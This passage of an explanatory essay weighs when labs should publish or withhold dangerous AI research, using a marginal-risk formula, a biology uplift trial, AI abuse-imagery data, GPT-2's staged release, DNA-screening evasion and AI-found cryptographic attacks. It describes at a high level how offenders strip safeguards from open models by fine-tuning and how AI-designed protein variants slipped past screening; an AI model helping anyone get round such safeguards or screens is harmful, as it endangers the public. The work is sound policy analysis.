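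The next kind of evidence is a measurement of how much the method helps a would-be attacker compared with existing tools. The lab recruits people with the skills of a typical thief, gives half of them the method and leaves the rest with whatever is already available. If the first group breaks in more often, the method helps more than existing tools do. The result applies only to the kind of people, task and tools in the study. The study doesn't show how many thieves there are or whether they would bother to use the method.

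A working attack on a system in use shows that people are exposed now, even if nobody has been harmed yet. In the example, the lab gets permission to try its attack on a hospital's live system, and the attack works. (For lattice encryption, a newer kind meant to resist quantum computers, the equivalent is an attack that breaks the versions people use.) It is still unknown whether publication would help thieves more than it would help the hospital repair the flaw.

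The strongest evidence is documented victims. For example, patients' records might appear for sale, and investigators might trace the theft to a published method. This establishes that the harm happens and how, but not how much publication contributed, because the thieves might have got in some other way without it. Such evidence also arrives only after people have been harmed.

This order ranks evidence by how sure it can make us that the harm is real, but a lab also has to consider how large the harm is. Fair evidence of a large harm, such as an epidemic, may matter more than good evidence of a nuisance. The evidence can also arrive in a different order. Sexual images made with AI have documented victims, although nobody has run a controlled trial of how much the tools help offenders. In biology, researchers have run such a trial without anyone being hurt.

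### What a publication adds to existing danger

The case for withholding a paper depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk that publication adds beyond what people could already do. Harm that would have happened without publication is not a reason to withhold the paper.

Kapoor and colleagues adapted six steps from computer security to assess the added risk of an open model. An analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then describes the danger that exists without the open model, and the defences that people already have against it. The analyst needs all three to estimate how much danger the model adds. The last two steps are to ask how easily defenders could adapt and to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

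The team applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had made society less safe, though they were not necessarily wrong. Some of the disagreement between studies arose because they covered different steps. For example, a study showing that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses is less alarming if another shows that the same information is on the internet.

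The framework contains no arithmetic, but its questions fit into a formula:

net harm = N × Δp × D × T − B

N is the number of attackers capable of using the publication, including people who could not have attacked at all before. Δp is the increase in each attacker's chance of succeeding in a given year. D is the damage done by one success, and T is the counterfactual delay in years. B is the benefit to defenders over that time.

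Here is the hospital example with invented figures.

| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Groups able to use the method (N) | 200 |
| Rise in each group's yearly chance of success (Δp) | 3 percentage points, from 2% to 5% |
| Damage from one successful theft (D) | $2 million |
| Counterfactual delay (T) | Half a year |
| Losses that hospitals avoid by reading the paper (B) | $4 million |

Publication leads to six extra thefts a year (200 × 0.03), which cost $12 million, or $6 million over the half-year. Hospitals save $4 million, so the net harm is $2 million. On these figures, the lab should not publish the whole paper.

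The answer reverses if the method raises each group's chance of success by one percentage point instead of three. The thefts then cost $2 million, and publication does $2 million more good than harm. The lab could also publish the paper without the working code. If only 40 groups could then use the method, the extra thefts would cost $1.2 million. Hospitals might still save $3 million, because they need to know about the flaw more than they need a program that exploits it. Withholding only the code would then be better than withholding the whole paper.

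If another lab is going to publish within a month, the harm and the hospitals' savings both shrink to about a sixth, so whichever was larger is still larger. A short counterfactual delay therefore makes the decision less important but doesn't change what the lab should do, unless attackers or defenders act much faster than the other side. Delays are often short among the leading labs. For example, rivals matched o1 in about four months.

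The formula counts the benefit to defenders but not to scientists, or to patients who would gain from better software. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their framework, which does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model or what is lost by not releasing it. They also warn that the framework cannot cover risks nobody has thought of.

Most of the numbers in the formula are also hard to find. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations of open models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools. Without that comparison there is no estimate of Δp, and the rest of the formula is of little use.

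Even a sound estimate goes out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little danger in automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for such searches, attackers already had other automated tools, and defenders could use the models too. Closed models were not obviously safer, because a company watching its users cannot easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from an engineer doing the same. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that the balance between the two would not shift much as models improved. Mythos is skilled at finding such flaws, which is a reason to repeat the analysis.

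The 2026 framework proposes agreed triggers for doing so. It gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical for anyone who gets past its safeguards. People can also weaken those safeguards after release by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small set of examples). An evaluation on the day of release would miss these later changes.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

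Many people fear that AI's worst harms will come in biology, the field with the best direct measurement of Δp. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its known genetic sequence.

The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet. One group, of 77, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people could not use language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The team told them what to achieve but not how. They had five tasks, and the three at the core of the sequence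 were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

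Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models making beginners anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

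The interval includes the possibility of no effect, so this result doesn't show danger, but it doesn't rule danger out either. The team designed the trial expecting 18.8% of people to complete the sequence with the internet and 40.4% with models. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

For the core sequence alone, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, this implies a completion rate with models of roughly 9%, with a range of about 5% to 16%. Models could therefore raise the chance of success by as much as nine percentage points or lower it by two. That range might not affect a lab's decision if the harm were minor, but the difference between its two ends would matter a great deal if the harm were a pandemic.

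Other results suggest that the models helped people with intermediate steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. That group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people using the models thought less of them by the end than in the second week. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA task. The models had done very well on written biology tests, but those results were a poor guide to what a beginner could do with their help.

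The trial also left out much of what an attacker would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project, so success in the trial would have exaggerated a beginner's ability to carry out an attack. But the trial may have understated the risk in another way, because an attacker with more practice using language models might get more help from them. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access to a model never showed it a picture of their work.

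Most important, the trial tested mid-2025 models, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is still useful to a lab deciding whether to release weights, because the companies' safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests, were switched off. Someone running an open model at home wouldn't have those classifiers either.

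The team had to decide whether to publish its own paper, because it describes which steps beginners fail at and which they don't. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks before authorising release. The board included a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped to fund the trial.

### Open image models and their victims

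Harm from sexual images made with AI has already been observed. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and has them removed. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) states that IWF analysts sometimes recognise an image as artificial only because they know the child and know that the event never took place. These children were abused earlier, and offenders have used images of that abuse to create new ones.

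In the newest count, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as illegal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025 (Free Press Journal, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026, citing the Guardian).

The comparison makes the growth look steadier than it has been, because 2025 was a low year for stills. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025, of which 8,029 came from 2025. That leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all stills. In 2025, stills fell to about 4,500, while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. IWF analysts say they have seen offenders move from stills to video. Even compared with 2024, 6,310 stills in half a year is rapid growth.

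The numbers also depend on where the charity's analysts search and what the public reports to them. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* explains that, in its 2024 data, analysts recorded an image as AI-generated only if its source or hidden data suggested it was, so they probably missed some. AI material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery the IWF deals with.

Reports from children are more direct evidence of victims. Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, lets under-18s in the UK ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 involved illegal images, already more than the 221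 in all of 2025. Children can only say that they think an image is fake, not how someone made it, so some of the fakes may come from ordinary photo-editing software.

Adults are victims too, mostly women. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models on Hugging Face and Civitai, two popular websites that host AI models, that people had adapted to produce images of particular individuals. These ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. People had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models targeted women. Many showed signs of being intended for intimate imagery. The study counted models and downloads, so it doesn't show how many images people made or how many victims there were.

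The IWF's figures do not measure how much of this harm open models added, because they do not separate images made with open models from those made with closed services, some of which launched without adequate safeguards. Before open image models arrived, people had made fake sexual images with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women using earlier AI techniques. But *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (2025)* describes the arrival of open image models in 2021–22 as a "significant step-change", because people without technical skills could now use these models. The IWF also suggests that the release of several open video models in 2025 may have contributed to that year's surge.

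The case against open weights rests mainly on how offenders use them. Someone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, train it on pictures of a particular person and run the result on a home computer, where no company can see or stop it. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 adapted models on a single dark-web forum, some of them trained to reproduce identified victims of abuse. A company that keeps its weights private can filter requests, block users and repair weak safeguards.

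### Which part of the research does the harm?

This evidence concerns released models and shouldn't be applied to everything published about them. A paper explaining how image models work helps people who can already build one, which takes specialist skills, a huge collection of pictures and a lot of computing power. Few offenders have all of these. Training code saves a skilled engineer some time, but they still need the pictures and computing power. Weights remove nearly all of these obstacles because the developer has already trained the model. The harm to children is therefore good evidence against releasing an image model's weights without effective safeguards, but poor evidence against publishing the science.

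Microsoft researchers' 2021 paper on low-rank adaptation is harder to judge, because the technique has many harmless uses as well as harmful ones. The paper presented it as a way to adapt language models with less computing power, by training a small addition and leaving the original model unchanged. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) now blames the technique for driving the spread of child sexual abuse imagery, since it lets ordinary users adapt image models to depict particular victims.

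The concrete-harm position would have favoured publishing that paper in 2021, when any such misuse was at most conceivable. Even in hindsight, I find it hard to see a better decision, because withholding the paper would have left other ways to adapt a model, and someone else might soon have found the one it describes. Withholding the weights of image models, by contrast, would have stopped offenders from adapting those models at all.

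Labs also can't withhold the weights of models they have already released. Kapoor and colleagues note that many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. They think action against the specially adapted models is feasible and warranted. The Free Press Journal reports that Britain has taken this approach by making it a crime to adapt a model to create child abuse imagery or to distribute such a model.

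### When waiting for victims is too late

Developers of open image models could have learned from the first victims only after the weights had spread. Some harms are too severe to allow even one case, such as a pandemic started with the help of a published method. A rule that required documented victims would justify withholding that method only after people had died. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that with dangerous technology in general, he fears the consequences of acting more than the consequences of holding back, which he calls "the appropriate stance in the face of unrecoverable failures".

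The formula supports him up to a point. Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing a model adds a one-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, which few benefits to defenders would outweigh. No trial could detect such a small change in risk. But nobody could check the one-in-100,000 figure, and a critic who assumed one in a billion would get an expected toll of 0.01 deaths. If an imagined catastrophe is enough to justify secrecy, the concrete-harm position has the same weakness as the acceleration argument.

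Its supporters can reply that a lab can agree on warning signs in advance and act when one appears, without waiting for victims or relying on speculation. For a model that might help people make viruses, the sign could be a trial in which beginners using the model succeed much more often than beginners without it. For a tool that finds software flaws, it could be a working attack on a system in use. Both signs come before anyone is hurt, and both are evidence that other researchers can examine.

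A lab can choose its own threshold for withholding a model's weights. Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how much help to a beginner counts as meaningful, and four rules that all seem reasonable would split evenly on the results of their trial. A lab that withholds weights only after a statistically significant rise in completed sequences would have released the models, as would one that withholds them once 10% of beginners using a model succeed. But a lab that acts when a model probably helps would have withheld them, since the analysis put the chance of some benefit on a typical task at about 85%. A lab that withholds weights until a trial rules out a doubling of success would also have withheld them.

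The size of the possible harm can help a lab choose a standard of evidence. If a mistake would only lose money that insurers can repay, the lab can reasonably publish until a study shows a clear increase in risk. But the lab has good reason to require a study that rules out a large increase before it publishes anything that could kill millions of people, and the biology trial did not rule one out. Under this rule, a lab would withhold the weights of a capable biology model, or the particular details that a study found useful to attackers, but could still publish most research. People could disagree about what counts as a large increase, but a lab that states its threshold before seeing the results cannot quietly change it afterwards.

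## Does publishing a dangerous finding help attackers or defenders more?

In the invented example, hospitals saved $4 million because they read about the flaw in their software and could repair it. Many dangerous findings describe problems that defenders can't fix. If nobody can develop a vaccine, a paper on how to make a virus does little for doctors but may still help someone start an epidemic.

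Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain what makes a publication help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the benefits that openness brings to science and the economy. A paper that helps attackers more than defenders could therefore still be worth publishing for other reasons.

### What each side gains

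Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered its findings themselves or learned them from other attackers anyway. To use the findings, they also have to come across the paper, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, such as money, equipment or practical skill. Even a paper about defence can help them, since knowing how a detector works makes it easier to evade.

People who can apply a finding but could not have made it therefore gain the most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and its limits depend on what a lab publishes. An original insight mostly helps experts who were close to having it themselves, while code and weights help people with less skill or money. The zone is widest for a finding that few people could make but almost anyone could use. Similarly, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank,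 told Axios in 2018 that suppression might be justified if a harmful finding was hard to discover but easy to reproduce.

Defenders also benefit only from information they did not already have. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses, but redundant when there is only one way to misuse it and that way is obvious. When a warning does tell defenders something new, its benefit depends on how many people start working on a defence, whether an effective one exists and how quickly it can reach everyone who needs it.

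Software does well on all of these. Programmers can often write a patch, a small repair to a program, within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the master key for the whole building. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks in each building by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually gets it fixed. Published designs for uranium centrifuges favour attackers even more, because they help a country make a bomb but don't help its neighbour protect itself.

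The net-harm formula includes how soon another lab would publish the same result, which Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore. If every researcher publishes because somebody else is about to, nobody holds back. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a good question for a conference writing rules for all its authors, but it could mislead a lab that is deciding alone, because withholding a result prevents little harm if another lab publishes it a week later.

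### Why AI may be harder to defend against than software flaws

In 2019 several AI teams argued that publishing dangerous work would help defenders, as it often does in computer security. Researchers at the University of Washington built a language model called Grover to write fake news, then published the code so that others could study the threat and prepare for it. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, gave a similar reason for releasing his team's model.

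Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison with computer security holds, because much misuse of AI exploits how people deal with one another rather than a fault in a program. In their example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that is too useful to give up and that no software patch can fix.

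A detector for artificial speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor phone calls, pay for the computing power and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also learn to evade detectors. When Grover's developers filtered its articles through their detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect unless the developers retrained the detector on many of them.

The likely defenders also have less to learn from publication, because large platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and would often discover a useful insight before most attackers did. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and that this would happen more often than in computer security.

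Events since then support them on fraud and fake text. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the criminals used AI to imitate senior colleagues. In July 2023 OpenAI withdrew a tool for recognising AI-written text because it was too inaccurate. By the company's own figures, it caught only 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing.

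Their argument fits less well when the weakness is in an AI product, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Models such as Mythos find flaws in software, which can also be patched if somebody has time to write and install the patches. Whether defenders benefit from a publication therefore depends less on whether it concerns AI than on what an attacker has to get past to use it.

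### GPT-2: nine months without a defence

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible misuses: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, producing abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). These were hypothetical, with no victims or measured increase in risk. OpenAI published a paper and released a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

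OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, while the field discussed the implications of such models. It also said it was not sure that withholding the full model was the right decision. In May 2019 it adopted a staged release.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
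|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. The last increase in size added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the one before, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the full model. The comparison is a rough measure of marginal risk, since people could already use the 774-million-parameter version. But it measures only how believable the text was, not how easily someone could steer the model towards a particular purpose. Critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to direct to be much use for propaganda. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the Grover model and Socher's model had already begun to solve that problem, and they recommend judging a line of research by what is likely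 to follow from it rather than by the faults of one model.

OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found no code written for those purposes and no instances of actual misuse, though it conceded that it could not know about every threat. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that the model could be adapted to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI released the full model despite this laboratory demonstration of one of its fears.

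OpenAI chose its own research partners, which could have made them reluctant to criticise it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, so that testers can report unflattering results without fear of losing it. There is no sign that OpenAI's partners held back criticism of GPT-2, since the Middlebury and Cornell findings were not reassuring. In one Cornell test, 72% of readers found a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples.

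As a defence, OpenAI worked on a program to recognise GPT-2's writing. It caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a system in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The difference matters because most writing online was genuine. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 genuine ones. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and flag only 990 genuine posts.

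Other developers caught up while this work was going on. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times the size. None of them had released a full-size version. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of building language models, published the weights of their full-size version. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students adapted code that Grover's developers had published, so OpenAI's decision to withhold its training code did little to stop them.

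The Brown team argued that many others could do the same, and that language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI's results partly support the second claim, since its detector became more reliable after training on text from larger models. But OpenAI built that detector from a different model and samples of GPT-2's writing. It had published large sets of such samples in May, which defenders could use to work on detection but which were much less useful to a spammer who needed new text on a chosen subject.

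Most of the other groups held back, but that couldn't make up for one release. Connor Leahy, a student who had also trained a copy, decided not to publish it. He explained in *Addendum* that even an imperfect model might help someone build a better one with less computing power. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, on 5 November according to Synced (2019), the Brown version had been public for more than two months.

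The staged release therefore kept a full-size model from the public for about six months. Researchers used the time to study detection and bias, and OpenAI drew up a legal agreement for sharing models with other organisations. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI thought the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating. But nobody produced a reliable defence against fake text, and there is no good evidence that the delay prevented any harm. No known wave of abuse followed the full release.

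Some of the misuse that OpenAI feared did occur later, with better models. In May 2024 the company reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its products, though it saw no sign that AI had brought them much larger audiences. Clark, who had helped announce GPT-2 and was by then at Anthropic, looked back on the decision around the same time. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him as saying that people who forecast the dangers of AI have "a poor record" of judging the timing, scale and severity of those dangers.

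Keeping GPT-2's weights secret for longer would have achieved little, because the cost of reproducing the model fell so fast. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that training the original had cost about $43,000, and reported that he could now train a slightly better model for about $73 (Willison, 2026). Staged release can also fail much sooner. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

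### A warning about poisons, without the recipe

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, published by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues in March 2022, describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines. The company's model proposes new molecules and normally favours those it predicts to be safe. To prepare for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers made it favour predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical-warfare agents, and others were new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

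Nobody made or tested any of these molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug research, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but did not show that the new molecules were poisonous. The team published the result as a warning, but withheld the operational detail and did not list the new molecules.

An attacker would have gained little from the published part. Similar software and toxicity data were already public, so a skilled chemist could have had the same idea, and anyone without that skill could not have made the substances. The withheld list would have been more useful to a capable attacker because it would have saved them the search.

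Defenders could use the warning, but they had no patch to write, and the list would have been little use to most of them. Government chemists might have wanted the list for their own controls, but the company could have shown it to them privately. The warning could help because the researchers admitted that they had worked on drug discovery for decades without seriously considering how someone might misuse their methods, so their colleagues had probably not considered it either. The researchers suggested controlling access to such models, setting up a hotline for reporting suspected misuse and teaching science students about the problem. These measures might make misuse less likely, but none would stop somebody who already had the software.

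Waiting a year to publish would have changed little, because no fix was coming. The researchers could instead publish the warning, which was useful to defenders, and withhold the molecules indefinitely, since those were useful mainly to attackers.

### Repairing DNA screening before publication

Anyone who designs a protein on a computer still needs DNA with the instructions for making it, and usually orders that DNA from a specialist company. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a "key choke point" because it turns a digital design into something physical. The companies use software to screen orders for sequences that resemble those of known toxins and other dangerous proteins. AI design tools make this screening harder because they can change a protein's sequence considerably while trying to preserve its function.

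In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes could defeat the software. Microsoft researchers led the project, which began in 2023. Heise online reports that the team used freely available AI tools to produce more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four screening systems. Thousands passed undetected, according to Microsoft's summary of the study.

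The team delayed publishing this result. *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team first worked with DNA-synthesis companies to test their screening and develop patches. GlobalSpec reports that in a second trial, the patched software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. These were the variants that the team thought most likely to work like the original proteins. *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, after the patches were in use.

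The 97% figure doesn't measure how much safer the world became. All the variants were computer predictions, so some that escaped detection might have been harmless in reality. The patched software also still missed 3% of the most dangerous group, and it protects only the companies that install it. One outside expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting dangerous proteins nobody has designed yet would be a harder problem.

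By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, though, this was a good finding to share with defenders. The design tools were already public, so a capable attacker might have discovered the gap without the paper. A few companies could close it by updating their software, and they needed to know which sequences had got through.

The data could help attackers as well as other biosecurity researchers, so the team gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit based in Geneva. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the paper's contributors, explained the arrangement in a blog post that month. Experts review each request, approved researchers sign an agreement before receiving anything, and the most hazardous material has the strictest conditions. Material can be made public later if the danger passes. This arrangement,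 known as managed access, let *Science* publish the finding without everything another team would need to repeat the work. Critics who want to check the results must apply for permission, which is a real drawback for science even if the reviewers are fair.

### Who uses the time?

Whether delaying publication prevents harm depends largely on who knows about the weakness during the delay. Suppose attackers who found a weakness on their own carry out one attack a month, and publication raises this to ten. Once defenders hear of the weakness, they need four months to build and install a repair, which brings the rate back down to one. With these invented figures, the total numbers of attacks over two years are as follows.

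| What the lab does | Attacks before the repair | Attacks after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Tells nobody for four months, then publishes | 44 | 16 | 60 |
| Tells defenders at once, then publishes after four months | 4 | 20 | 24 |

In this example, keeping the finding completely secret for four months prevents no attacks, because it only postpones the dangerous period. If defenders use those months to prepare the repair, the delay prevents 36 attacks. The screening study is close to this third case, although nobody knows how many attacks it prevented, if any.

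If no repair is possible, publishing at once leads to 240 attacks in two years, and publishing after four months leads to 204. The delay still prevents 36 attacks, but the rate rises to ten a month as soon as the delay ends. For a lab in that position, choosing a publication date matters less than deciding whether to keep any part of the finding secret permanently, as Urbina and colleagues did with their molecules.

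Misuse of GPT-2 was closer to a problem with no fix. OpenAI did involve defenders during the delay, but the people who needed protection were everyone who reads things online, and no organisation could send them all a fix. Gokaslan, interviewed by Shevlane and Dafoe, objected to the length of OpenAI's delay because computer security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. That is often long enough for programmers to fix the flaw, but nobody could say how long a defence against machine-written text would take, or whether one was possible.

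## What happened when AI systems found weaknesses in encryption?

Engineers can replace a weak encryption method, but replacing it everywhere may take a decade. In 2026 Anthropic twice had to decide what to do with attacks on encryption that its Claude models had found. Both times it concluded that nobody could use the attack against a system in use, told selected people about it, and later published the method. The second time, the wait between telling them and publishing ended in a public scare.

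The attacks targeted four cryptographic schemes. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data with a key that sender and receiver share. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on such a key over an insecure connection. ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update, and HAWK was a candidate for the same purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted ML-KEM and ML-DSA in 2024 to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, older methods that a large enough quantum computer could break.

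All of these except AES depend on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points that extends forever in every direction. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions. In hundreds of dimensions, with only an awkward description of the grid to work from, mathematicians know no quick way to do it, even on a quantum computer. ML-KEM and ML-DSA base their keys on problems of this kind. They use structured lattices, which follow extra algebraic rules, so that a fairly short key can describe a huge grid. Even so, *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) puts the data that two computers must exchange at 2,272 bytes for a common version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve method. The keys would be far larger without the extra rules, but those rules may also give an attacker something to exploit.

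### An attack on a scheme that nobody used

According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK was the only lattice-based candidate among the nine that NIST advanced in May 2026 to the third round of its search for additional signature schemes. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One copy of the model rejected the central idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it.

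Earlier research had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make the scheme vulnerable to attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one until Mythos did. For HAWK-256, a small version made only as a target for attacks, the discovery cut the expected work from 2^64 steps (2 to the power of 64) to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model then recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 challenges within hours on a single server. The larger versions intended for real use remained impractical to break. But HAWK's designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security of those versions, and small keys were much of the scheme's appeal.

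Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Mythos made the best seven-round attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker must still obtain the encrypted form of 2^105 messages of their own choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

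Neither result exposed anyone to attack. No product used HAWK, and the attack on it did not carry over to other lattice schemes. In the net-harm formula, the damage from a successful attack was therefore zero, so publication could not have been harmful however many attackers there were. Publication had a clear benefit, because NIST holds its competitions in public so that people find such flaws before anyone depends on the winning scheme.

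Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack on HAWK in June and gave advance copies of its findings to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published both attacks, with code that demonstrated the one on HAWK and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is only now moving to new ones.

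The private notice in June let the people who knew HAWK best check the result for mistakes before the announcement, though it prevented no attacks because there was nothing to attack. Anthropic had reason to want their help. Mythos found the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic also held back the details of some newer results that it did not yet fully understand. One was an attack that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer against 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices.

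Secrecy about HAWK would probably not have lasted. On 17 July, 11 days before Anthropic's release, Hengyi Luo posted a different and weaker attack on the scheme, found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two years of human review had found neither attack, and then people using two rival companies' models each found one within weeks. This doesn't show that anyone else was about to discover the symmetry used in Anthropic's attack. Still, Luo's paper would have drawn other researchers to HAWK even if Anthropic had said nothing, and many of them would have had similar models. Secrecy seems more likely to have delayed the discovery by weeks or months than by years.

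HAWK, however, was an obvious target because it was the last lattice scheme in a public contest. Anthropic says that many ciphers in modern systems have received much less scrutiny than they deserve. A flaw in one of those might stay secret for longer, and publishing it would be more dangerous because people rely on the cipher.

### A faster attack that nobody could run

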